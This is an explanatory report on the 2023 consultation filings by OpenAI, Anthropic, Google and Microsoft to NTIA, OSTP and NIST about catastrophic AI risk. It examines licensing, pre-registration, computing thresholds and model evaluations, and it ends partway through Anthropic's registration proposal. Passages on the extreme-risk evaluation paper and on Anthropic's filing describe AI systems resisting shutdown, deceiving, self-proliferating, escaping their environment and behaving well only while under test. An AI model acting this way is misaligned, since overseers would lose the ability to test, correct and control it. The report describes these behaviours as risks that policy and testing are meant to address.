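# What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft told the US government about catastrophic AI risk in its 2023 consultations

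## The three consultations and the risk debate of spring 2023

In 2023 three parts of the US federal government asked the public how the country should govern artificial intelligence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, published its questions in April. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) followed in May, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, in December. Four leading AI companies answered at least one of these requests: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner at the time.

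The companies' replies are public and dated, and they provide an early record of what the companies were willing to tell the government about catastrophic risk, meaning very large harms such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Readers need to know what the agencies asked to interpret the replies fairly, because a company that doesn't mention bioweapons when answering a question about audits hasn't necessarily chosen to avoid the subject.

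### What a reply is, and what it binds anyone to

In a request for comment (or request for information), a federal agency asks the public questions and publishes the written replies, here called filings. The process is looser than the comment period on a proposed regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to give notice of rules they are considering and let the public comment on them, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) lists requests for information among the ways to supplement that process. None of the three 2023 notices contained a draft rule. NTIA wanted material for a report, OSTP for a national AI strategy, and NIST for guidelines and plans that a presidential order had assigned to it.

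A filing has very little legal force. OSTP and NIST stated that replies were voluntary, and NTIA let commenters skip any question. OSTP added that the government could not form a binding contract by accepting a reply as an offer. All three agencies treated the replies as public documents, and OSTP and NIST asked respondents to give their names or their organisation's name, but none of the agencies required sworn statements. A company could therefore ask for strict regulation in its filing and later oppose it without breaking a legally binding promise.

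A filing is useful evidence because it is signed and public, so legislators, rivals and journalists can quote it back to the company. But NTIA and OSTP told respondents to leave out proprietary information, and NIST refused any submission that came with a request for confidential treatment. A filing was therefore the wrong place for any alarming test results that a company regarded as secret. If a filing doesn't mention a particular danger, that is weak evidence about what the company knew.

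Companies have good reasons to answer anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda* reports that some observers consider the period before an agency publishes a proposed rule the most critical part of rulemaking. By the time it does, the agency has usually settled what problem it is solving. Firms also had existing practices to defend, since a firm has less to change if its own method becomes the official one. NTIA's notice cited Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and a Google toolkit for documenting models as examples of accountability tools already in use.

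### What the agencies asked

The Federal Register (2023), the government's daily gazette, published NTIA's notice first and the other two later in the year. The table lists the terms of each notice, with days counted from publication to deadline.

| | NTIA | OSTP | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 13 April 2023 | 26 May 2023 | 21 December 2023 |
| Replies due | 12 June 2023 | 7 July 2023 | 2 February 2024 |
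| Time to reply | 60 days | 42 days | 43 days |
| Questions | 34, many with sub-questions | 29 | Topic lists under three assignments, no numbered questions |
| Page limit | None stated | 10 | 25 |
| Intended product | Report on AI accountability policy | National AI Strategy | Safety guidelines, a report on synthetic content, a plan for global standards |

NTIA's request centred on assurance, meaning reliable evidence for people outside a company that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. In a later press release, NTIA (2023) compared this to financial audits, which give outsiders a reason to trust a firm's accounts. In the notice, NTIA distinguished an assessment, often an organisation's internal review of a system's risks, from an audit, often an external check against accepted benchmarks, but acknowledged that the literature uses both words loosely. The 34 questions fell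 under six headings: the aims of accountability, existing models for it, the systems and stages it should cover, the records and transparency it needs, the barriers to it, and government policy.

NTIA's questions hardly touch on severe risk. Question 4 comes closest. It is about whether accountability mechanisms can deal with "systemic and/or collective risks of harm", with examples ranging from workplace safety and the democratic process to "emergent risks", which the notice does not define. Question 5 concerns general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, but it is about how to inform people how such tools work and whether they meet standards. No question mentions weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. A company that wanted to discuss these risks could have done so in response to question 17, where NTIA asked how to scale accountability to risk and who should calculate the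 risk, or question 30, where it asked which agency should enforce a federal AI law. NTIA also invited comment on matters it had not raised.

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the report that resulted from the consultation, describes the request as covering "regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing", but none of the 34 questions contains the word "licensing". A company that proposed licences or brought up biological weapons in June 2023 was going further than the request required.

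NTIA had received roughly 1,447 written comments when the period closed. According to its 2024 report, about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Industry, including trade associations, supplied around 48% of the institutional comments, nonprofit advocates 37% and research organisations 15%. The four companies were therefore among some 84 industry commenters. NTIA also reported that an employee read every comment.

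OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was much broader and, on regulation, more direct. Its questions covered civil rights, democracy, jobs, public services and greenhouse gas emissions. In Question 3, OSTP asked whether voluntary or mandatory oversight would reduce risk, and suggested registration, incentives, certification and licensing in other sectors as possible models. In Question 7, it asked about the national security risks of AI and how to mitigate them, but did not specify which risks. Respondents could give their views on licensing under Question 3, but had only ten pages for their entire response. OSTP also promised to consider comments already submitted to NTIA, so a company that had filed there in June had a reason to send OSTP a short response or none.

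By December the questions had become technical. To carry out parts of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had issued on 30 October, NIST (2023) asked how to measure the ways AI might worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks or strengthen hostile hackers, for example by helping them find and exploit vulnerabilities. It also asked how to design tests for these dangers. The notice also covered watermarking, bias, human rights and international standards, but it was the only one of the three requests to name mass-casualty weapons. Companies that discussed bioweapons in their replies to NTIA, unlike those that did so in reply to NIST, therefore raised the subject unprompted.

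NIST issued its request in 2023, but replies were due in February 2024. It allowed 43 days for comment, across the winter holidays, when the usual period is 60 days according to the *Glossary of Rulemaking Terms*. Business groups asked for at least 60 more days in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), dated 9 January.

### The extinction statement and the paper on extreme risks

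While companies were drafting their replies to NTIA, their leaders were describing AI risk in far starker terms. On 30 May 2023, thirteen days before NTIA's deadline, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single 22-word sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at the release.

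The signatories included people from all four companies. Among them were OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed and that the organisers had verified names by email or personal contact. The online list has grown since, so a name on it today does not prove that the person signed on the first day.

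The sentence was easy to sign partly because it contains no specific demand. An open letter in March had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and Time noted that the most powerful people at the AI companies had not signed it. Altman had faulted that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new statement was hardly more nuanced but had dropped the call for a pause. Signatories also signed as individuals. The statement is good evidence that senior people at the four companies were willing to name extinction as a risk in public, but it commits none of the companies to any measure. A consultation filing, by contrast, gives the company's own position and has to recommend what the government should do.

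*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a research paper from the same month, supplied much of the missing detail. It set out how developers could test for the most serious dangers. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. None worked at Microsoft, though the acknowledgements thank Horvitz for comments.

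"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks by their scale: tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. The last criterion is broad. Its examples include war between states, the disempowerment of governments, and "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". A reader who applied the definition literally to a company's filing would have to decide whether a paragraph on disinformation counts as a discussion of extreme risk.

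Evaluation, in their usage, is the empirical assessment of a model's properties, and they want two kinds of it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that might cause severe harm. An alignment evaluation tests whether it has a propensity to do so, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that its users never gave it. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities:

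- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test)
- self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere)

The rule for using the results is deliberately pessimistic in that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Bad enough results should delay or stop a training run, and in a mature system an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky run first. Shevlane and colleagues also urged policymakers to require external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems. By making catastrophic risk something that could be audited, the paper gave companies a way to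 raise it in response to NTIA's request, whose questions had left it out.

Some of this testing had begun. The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and testers had probed GPT-4's skill in cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals. But Shevlane and colleagues warned that a clean result does not prove a model safe. Testers cannot foresee every route to disaster, some abilities emerge only in larger models, and a model that recognises a test might behave well until it ends. They also called the ecosystem of outside auditors under-developed. Publishing results may show rivals or attackers what is possible, so the disclosure NTIA was interested in can sometimes conflict with the paper's safety aims.

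### The vocabulary of the filings

Red teaming is closely related to evaluation. Testers try to make a model fail or behave harmfully. Fixed evaluations give scores that can be compared between models. Red teaming depends more on the testers' skill, but it can uncover failures that nobody thought to include in a fixed test.

Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models. Under pre-registration, it must tell the government about a large training run before the run starts, but does not need permission. An agency that keeps a register can watch and ask questions, but it cannot refuse permission as a licensing agency can.

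Either rule needs a way to pick out the models it covers, preferably before they exist, and capability tests cannot do that because they need a model to test. One candidate is the amount of computing that goes into training, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The total for a training run is roughly

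number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training.

For example, 1,000 chips that each sustain 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days, perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer can estimate this total when planning the run, but can't tell from the total alone whether the finished model will be dangerous, because better methods can get more capability out of the same amount of computing.

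The last distinction is between passages that use an explicit term for the scale of harm, such as "catastrophic", "existential" or "extreme", and passages that describe a severe harm without one. An invented example of the first kind is "Future models may pose catastrophic risks that require federal attention." An invented example of the second is "A future model could walk an untrained person through the production of a contagious virus." A keyword search for the three terms would miss the second example, although it is the more specific warning. The same search would find nothing in NTIA's questions, OSTP's questions or NIST's topic lists, yet NIST was plainly asking about weapons that could kill thousands.

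## June 2023: OpenAI asks for registration and licensing of future models

OpenAI submitted its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) on 12 June, the day the comment period closed. Most of the filing describes what the company was already doing to make its products safe. Its one far-reaching proposal, that the government register and license future models, takes up the last four paragraphs. NTIA's questions had not mentioned licensing.

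### Existing law and OpenAI's own practice

OpenAI began by saying that many existing laws already applied to AI, including its own products, and that authorities in medicine, education and employment were adapting long-established rules to the technology. It called this sector-by-sector work a critical part of accountability, but it also expected some duties to apply to certain AI systems whatever their use. The reason is that OpenAI develops what it called "highly capable foundation models", which learn from large amounts of data and can then perform a wide range of tasks. A health regulator can judge a diagnostic tool built on GPT-4, but no sector regulator is responsible for GPT-4 itself.

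OpenAI's engineering approach needed an unusual amount of computing power, and the company regarded this as a "promising basis" for additional duties on "actors like us". It gave no computing threshold. It also asked the government to scope any new rules for such models carefully, so that everyone could still compete. Until new laws took full effect, it saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies on testing before release, tracing the origin of content and preventing abuse.

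OpenAI then described its existing practices, starting with system cards, which are public documents that explain how a system behaves, what risks it poses and what the developer has done about them. It had published two, for GPT-4 and for the image generator DALL-E 2. It preferred to describe the whole system rather than the model alone, because access controls, usage policies and monitoring affect the risk as much as the model does. OpenAI thought it reasonable for outsiders to expect this information, but it did not ask for a legal requirement to publish it.

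For red teaming, OpenAI used its own staff and outside testers, mostly academics and industry professionals, who got early access to systems under development. OpenAI chose the outside testers and evaluated their results itself, so this was not an external audit as NTIA uses the term. OpenAI argued that red teaming can reveal risks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

OpenAI also ran automated evaluations to compare versions of a model and help decide which to release. These measured how readily a model produced erotic content, hateful content and content related to self-harm, "among others". Tests for such material can't show whether a model would help someone build a weapon. In this part of its submission, OpenAI did not mention the outside tests of GPT-4 for self-proliferation and chemical purchases. It referred readers to the GPT-4 System Card for its earlier red teaming. A short passage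 on usage policies then covers refusals, automated detection of misuse, and warnings and bans for users who break the rules.

### Dangerous capabilities and outside assessment

OpenAI came closest to discussing catastrophic risk under the heading of open challenges. It wrote that as models grow more capable, "the scale and severity of the risks they may pose" grow too, particularly if a malicious actor directs the model or if the model is "not properly aligned with human values". Shevlane and colleagues' paper describes the same two ways a model could cause disaster, misuse and misalignment. OpenAI called measuring dangerous capabilities essential and said it was building evaluations for them, from simple automated tools to intensive tests by human experts.

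OpenAI did not name any of those capabilities, so someone who read only this filing could not tell whether it was worried about a pathogen, an attack on the power grid or a model that copies itself to other computers. The words "catastrophic", "existential" and "extreme" do not appear in the body of the text. "Severe" appears once, in the passage on usage policies, where it describes the cases in which OpenAI bans a user. OpenAI justified licensing by writing that future models "may" have capabilities dangerous enough to pose "significant risks to public safety", which is the filing's strongest phrase about harm.

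OpenAI's submission and the extinction statement that Altman had just signed had different purposes, so it is easy to read too much into the striking contrast between them. OpenAI compared the licensing of AI to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, all fields in which a failure can hurt many people who had no say. The proposal makes little sense unless the company had harms of that size in mind.

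OpenAI said independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable", but it wanted more clarity on how to select assessors with the right expertise and incentives, and on what standards they should apply. It said assessments would also have to account for how systems change over time. OpenAI was still considering its own approach, and it did not promise to submit its models to outside auditors or ask the government to require anyone to do so.

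### The licensing passage

OpenAI firmly supported licensing in general but was tentative about every specific measure. The table lists each measure with the words OpenAI used to introduce it.

| Measure | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| Development of registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models | "We support" |
| Accountability duties in proportion to the danger, if those models do threaten public safety | "we believe they should" |
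| Disclosure and registration of training expected to produce highly capable models | "could be appropriate to consider" |
| A licence to create models likely to prove more capable than those already shown to be safe | "could be required" |
| Risk assessments before release, along with state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards, as duties of licensees | "could be required" |
| Licensing at the level of computing providers | "could also be a powerful complementary tool" |

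Even OpenAI's firm support is for developing requirements, which a company could support without accepting any particular rule. It also applies to "future generations" of models, so the proposal excludes GPT-4 and every other model then on sale.

A model would need a licence if, before it is created, someone judges that it will probably be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". OpenAI did not say who would make that judgment, how to compare the capabilities of two models, or who decides that an earlier model has been shown to be safe. The last omission is serious because, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned, a clean test result does not prove that a model is safe.

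The trigger is also relative. Read literally, it would let a company build a model without a licence once a regulator had accepted another company's equally capable model as safe, even if the new model had much worse safeguards. The threshold would rise each time a regulator accepted a more capable model as safe. OpenAI may not have intended this.

Registration would apply more broadly than licensing, because it would cover any training expected to produce a highly capable foundation model, even if the model was unlikely to surpass earlier ones. It was meant to give policymakers enough notice of new models to design rules for them. OpenAI did not specify when a developer would have to disclose a training run, but the word "expected" suggests disclosure before the model exists. OpenAI's only firm demand was that the government keep the disclosed information secure.

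A licence "to create" a model implies permission before training, but the risk assessment that OpenAI listed as a possible duty comes before deployment, after the model has been trained. The filing therefore leaves open what a developer would have to show to get permission to train. It is also unclear whether regulators would license companies, as in banking, or individual models, much as drug regulators approve individual products.

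OpenAI's comment covers computing providers in a single sentence, which could mean that providers need licences themselves or that they must check their customers' licences. Either requirement would probably make licensing easier to enforce, because even a developer that ignored the regulator would need a great deal of computing to train a leading model, and relatively few companies can supply it. A comment from the same docket, published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI, 2023), gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples of such providers. Google and Microsoft also responded to the consultation, so they could have ended up helping to enforce OpenAI's proposal.

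OpenAI closed by acknowledging "many open questions" about the design of registration and licensing, and offered to work on them with policymakers.

### Altman's testimony in May

Altman had been much more specific four weeks earlier. On 16 May 2023 he testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. The written version, Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), is on OpenAI's website with a submission date of 22 June, so readers could wrongly think it came after the NTIA filing.

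The main differences appear in his answers to questions, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that part of the AI community might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. Altman offered three:

- a new agency to license work on models beyond a set level of capability, with the power to revoke licences
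- safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, such as whether a model can replicate itself and escape
- independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency

In its June filing, OpenAI did not propose a new agency or a power to revoke licences. Altman had proposed requiring independent audits in May, but the company now wrote only that they "may be increasingly valuable". It mentioned dangerous-capability evaluations without giving self-replication as an example.

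Altman had also told Senator Jon Ossoff, who asked what a law should cover, that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used for a model, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought more accurate but harder to write. Asked for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and models that could help create "novel biological agents". His view on timing matched the later filing. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that current models did not need a licensing scheme, but that one would be necessary as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities.

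Altman's language about the worst outcomes was more guarded than his policy proposals. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he had not answered the question. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", using the same adjective, "significant", as the filing.

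Altman was answering senators on the spot, and several of them had proposed an agency before he did, while OpenAI could draft its filing carefully and knew that competitors would read it. But his first suggestion to Kennedy was a considered reform, and he repeated parts of it to several senators, so it is unlikely to have been a slip. The filing is better evidence of what the company was prepared to put in writing. Neither the testimony nor the filing bound OpenAI to a position. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman next testified before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not leave American AI "slowed down".

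### Would licences protect incumbents?

Marcus favoured licensing, but at the hearing he raised the suspicion that a leading company that asks for licences wants to keep competitors out. He told senators that the danger was regulatory capture, in which rules appear to do something, achieve little and impose a burden that large companies can bear but small ones cannot.

Chilson and Rinehart, two fellows of the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, developed the argument more fully in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2023), filed in the NTIA docket. They argued that compliance costs weigh most on small firms and new entrants. The market then consolidates, and the remaining large firms have less reason to respond to their customers, who have fewer alternatives. Incumbents may also shape the rules to suit themselves.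 Chilson and Rinehart filed on the same day as OpenAI and were discussing mandatory accountability measures in general, not replying to the licensing proposal. Their argument applies more strongly to licensing, though, because a firm can't start without a licence but may still be able to trade after failing an audit.

Chilson and Rinehart accepted that regulation can be justified if the government identifies an actual or likely market failure, shows that its intervention would improve matters and finds that the benefits exceed the costs. One recognised type of market failure is harm to people outside the transaction, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be such people. The real disagreement with OpenAI was over evidence. Chilson and Rinehart held that hypothesising a problem is not enough, whereas OpenAI wanted requirements for models that did not exist yet, whose dangers nobody could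 demonstrate.

Researchers from Stanford and Princeton argued in the Stanford HAI comment that restricting who may build advanced models could reduce safety as well as competition. They favoured open-source models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are publicly available. Outside experts can inspect such models and find flaws in them. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single vulnerability could affect them all. The researchers cited a post on superintelligence by Altman and two OpenAI colleagues as an example of the view they opposed. They also referred readers to an essay in which two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, called licensing neither feasible nor effective.

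They accepted that open models carry risks. They proposed requiring transparent evaluations before release, enforcing existing rules against companies that build products on the models, and strengthening the places attackers would target, such as social media platforms and software codebases. That is a plausible answer to disinformation and hacking, but it is much less clear what the government could strengthen quickly enough to stop a new pathogen. They did not discuss biological agents, Altman's example from May.

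OpenAI did not mention in its filing the objection that licensing would favor incumbents, but its request for careful scoping serves as a reply. It said rules should preserve the ability of all actors "to fairly compete and innovate", and a threshold based on computing power would place the extra duties on companies of OpenAI's size. Altman had said more bluntly in the Senate that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with a lighter framework for start-ups, open-source developers and independent researchers, although he added that a smaller model could still cause great harm.

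This protects a start-up that works well behind the leaders. It does less for one that wants to overtake them, because it would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. If regulators read the relative trigger in OpenAI's filing literally, it would ease the problem for companies that only want to catch up. Altman also saw an advantage in having few developers at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch, though he acknowledged dangers too. He and the open-model researchers agreed that strict rules and a concentrated industry might go together, but they disagreed about whether that would make anyone safer.

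Some supporters of strict rules for the most powerful systems had no leading model of their own to protect. One was Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy nonprofit. In *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), he argued that the government should reserve licensing and external audits for the most powerful systems, especially those nobody had built yet. He thought existing law could handle current models, and that regulating them too early might push investment towards larger and more dangerous ones, leaving less time to prepare.

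Hammond's threshold was also more concrete than OpenAI's. He proposed setting it at the computing power needed to match or surpass GPT-4 on a robust set of benchmarks, and updating it as hardware and methods improved. Companies able to cross it would have to disclose their intention to do so and accept outside audits of their models' alignment and their own security. He conceded that computing power would eventually stop being a useful guide to capability, but considered the next five years important enough to justify a temporary framework.

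Hammond's comment also bears on whether licensing would protect incumbents. Only a few companies could afford to train large models from scratch, and he expected the next doubling in performance to raise the cost of training ten- to a hundredfold. If he was right, a licence requirement would exclude few firms that could otherwise afford to train such models. This argument weakens as training gets cheaper, unless regulators keep raising the licensing threshold. Microsoft also backed licensing in its own June filing, while Google opposed a new regulator. Support from Hammond and Marcus is better evidence against the charge of self-interest than support from Microsoft.

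### The lobbying over the EU AI Act

On 20 June, eight days after the NTIA deadline, Time published Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which drew on European Commission documents the magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests. The documents concerned the EU's draft AI Act, which would place its strictest requirements on systems classed as "high risk".

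According to Perrigo, OpenAI repeatedly argued to European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, should not fall into that class. In a seven-page white paper that September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose output people might mistake for human work, and recommended relying on labelling requirements instead. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, and permission to make safety updates to a system without a lengthy official assessment first.

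The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave foundation models a separate, shorter list of duties, such as risk assessments. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, told Time that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another advocacy group, thought the company was asking politicians to regulate it and then resisting their proposal to make its own safety measures the legal minimum.

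OpenAI replied that it had provided an overview of its safety approach in September 2022 at the request of EU policymakers, and had commented on the draft AI Act at the time. It said that the Act had changed considerably since then and that OpenAI still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that the company had supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category in the Act.

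The documents show what OpenAI wanted more clearly than what it achieved, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser rules on large AI providers. They also don't prove that OpenAI was insincere about licensing. The white paper was about the products of 2022 and the NTIA filing was about future models, and a company could consistently think that existing products were fairly safe and future models dangerous. That position was also commercially convenient, because it kept the products OpenAI was already selling out of the heaviest category of regulation in both the US and Europe.

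## June 2023: Anthropic proposes capability tests, a risk threshold and registration of large training runs

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, the company's 21-page reply to NTIA in June 2023, is mostly about testing. Anthropic thought that nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive way to evaluate existing advanced AI systems, let alone more capable ones, and it wanted the government to fund and help build one. The results would determine which models needed closer oversight. Unlike OpenAI, which had supported licensing for future models, Anthropic did not propose requiring a licence to develop AI, but one of its proposals would let the government stop a model's release.

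Anthropic began with a summary that covered three of NTIA's 34 questions, then answered eleven others individually. As a result, some of its most important proposals are in places where a reader might not look. For example, its computing threshold for registration is in an answer about record-keeping.

### Four types of evaluation

Anthropic called model evaluations a critical part of accountability but described the existing ones as "an incomplete patchwork". It divided them into four types and named weaknesses in each.

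| Type | Examples | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU (general knowledge and problem solving), BBQ (social bias), BIG-bench (204 assorted tests) | People seldom put multiple-choice questions to a chatbot. BBQ had no working public version, and the BIG-bench tests vary in quality |
| Third-party auditing | Stanford's HELM, which runs the same tests on many models; the Alignment Research Center's audits | Models respond best to different styles of prompt, so a uniform test can mislead. The Center's methods were at an early stage |
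| Human-in-the-loop | Red teaming; crowdworkers who choose between two models' answers | Testers may fail to find dangerous information that a model can still produce. Helpfulness and harmlessness may be the wrong qualities to measure |
| Model-generated or model-scored | A model writes true/false questions about traits such as a desire for power; software scores text for toxicity | Generated questions are hard to validate. The toxicity software often raises false alarms and can be biased against African American speech |

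*Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, which Anthropic published in October 2023, describes problems the company had running such tests. Changing MMLU's answer labels from letters to numbers, or adding a space, could shift accuracy by about 5%. Some of Anthropic's models scored zero on BBQ, which looked like progress because a zero indicates an unbiased model. One of the benchmark's developers, who worked at Anthropic, then asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not.

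A dangerous-capability evaluation could fail in the same way. A model that refuses a task, or fails to use the tools it needs, gets the same score as a model that lacks the capability being tested, so the developer may conclude that the model is safe. Anthropic's policy proposals depend on tests of this kind.

Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation was less mature than many people outside AI laboratories believed, and its first recommendation was more government funding for research. It had separately proposed giving NIST's AI programme an extra $15 million a year and about 22 more posts, which would roughly double the programme's staff.

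### The dangers Anthropic named

Anthropic expected dangerous-capability evaluations to become critical as developers used more computing power. Testers could use one or more of the four methods to find out whether a model had a dangerous ability or whether someone could draw one out of it.

Anthropic suggested, for example, that testers could study persuasion and misinformation by measuring how far a model changes the beliefs of a diverse sample of people. For systems that take dangerous actions on their own, they could check whether a model can upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons or launch offensive cyberattacks. Anthropic also mentioned deception and manipulation, and linked twice to Google DeepMind's blog post about the paper by Shevlane and colleagues.

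Anthropic's filing was more specific than OpenAI's, which had named no dangerous capability. But Anthropic did not say what kind of weapons it meant, and did not mention biological weapons. It also presented weapons design as something an autonomous system might do, and did not discuss a model that helps a person build a weapon. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic did discuss malicious people, mainly those who might steal models and customers who might retrain them for harmful purposes.

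The strongest general warning in Anthropic's submission is that the most advanced models can introduce unforeseen risks, "even rising to the level of national security concerns". The phrase "existential risks" appears once, on page 9, where Anthropic writes that the Alignment Research Center is leading an effort to detect them. Anthropic gives no view there on how likely such risks are. The words "catastrophic" and "extreme" do not appear in the submission.

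### How the risk threshold would work

The central proposal is a decision procedure, which Anthropic set out in its summary and repeated in its answer about the AI lifecycle:

1. Researchers develop better safety evaluations, with government funding, and use them to establish a risk threshold.
2. The government requires developers to evaluate all models against it.
3. If a model falls below the threshold, existing safety standards are probably sufficient. Someone verifies that the model complies with them, and the developer deploys it.
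4. If a model exceeds the threshold and its safety assessments and mitigations are insufficient, deployment halts. Regulators receive notice so that they can review the model immediately, and oversight becomes much stricter. Deployment can go ahead only after someone has determined the appropriate safeguards.

Suppose regulators test for autonomy with twelve tasks and set the risk threshold at eight. A model that completes three can go on sale once its developer has shown that it meets existing standards. A model that completes nine needs further safeguards, such as controls that stop it from running code without supervision. If those safeguards are inadequate, the release is halted.

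Anthropic did not say what happens when a model exceeds the threshold but has sufficient safeguards. The wording implies that the developer may release it, in which case the threshold allows dangerous capabilities as long as the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic did not say who would judge whether they are, or by what standard.

It was also unclear about who would halt the deployment. The instruction to notify regulators suggests that the developer stops first and then reports, while "before allowing deployment" implies that somebody has the authority to refuse. Since the evaluations would be mandatory and regulators would review the model, the natural reading is that the government could block its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic later asked for this power explicitly.

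For a model above the threshold, this procedure is close to the way drug regulators approve products, but it does not require a licence to develop the model. Anthropic's filing uses "licensing" only when discussing the ownership of works that AI generates. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government might refuse permission before a developer created the model, whereas Anthropic's procedure would apply only after the model existed. The government could then prevent its sale, but would still have to worry about theft or about what the developer did with it internally.

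Anthropic reduced this gap somewhat by recommending audits and assessments at checkpoints during training as well as before release. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that developers be obliged to stop training if the results at a checkpoint were bad enough, but Anthropic did not propose this.

The term "risk threshold" is also slightly misleading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses it only for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Anthropic's evaluations would measure what a model can do, so the paper's term for its proposal would be "capability threshold".

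A test can show that a model completes nine tasks out of twelve, but deciding whether nine is too many requires judging how many people would misuse the model, how well society could defend itself and how much harm it is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk. Anthropic's preference for capability tests is consistent with relying mainly on capability thresholds, but the company did not discuss how much risk would be acceptable, which must be decided before anyone can say where the threshold belongs.

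### Registration at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Anthropic wanted regulators to learn about powerful models earlier, because new capabilities tend to emerge in new and larger ones. Developers would pre-register large training runs with their home country's government. Anthropic suggested that registration could require seven items:

- model size
- type of model, such as a language model or one that also handles images
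- total computing power
- intended completion date
- safety plan and risk assessment
- monitoring and halting procedures
- responsible team members

The first four would let a regulator know what was coming and when. The remaining three are more demanding because a company would have to think about what might go wrong and who would stop the run before it could supply them. Anthropic did not propose that the regulator approve the safety plan, so a developer could register a poor plan and begin training.

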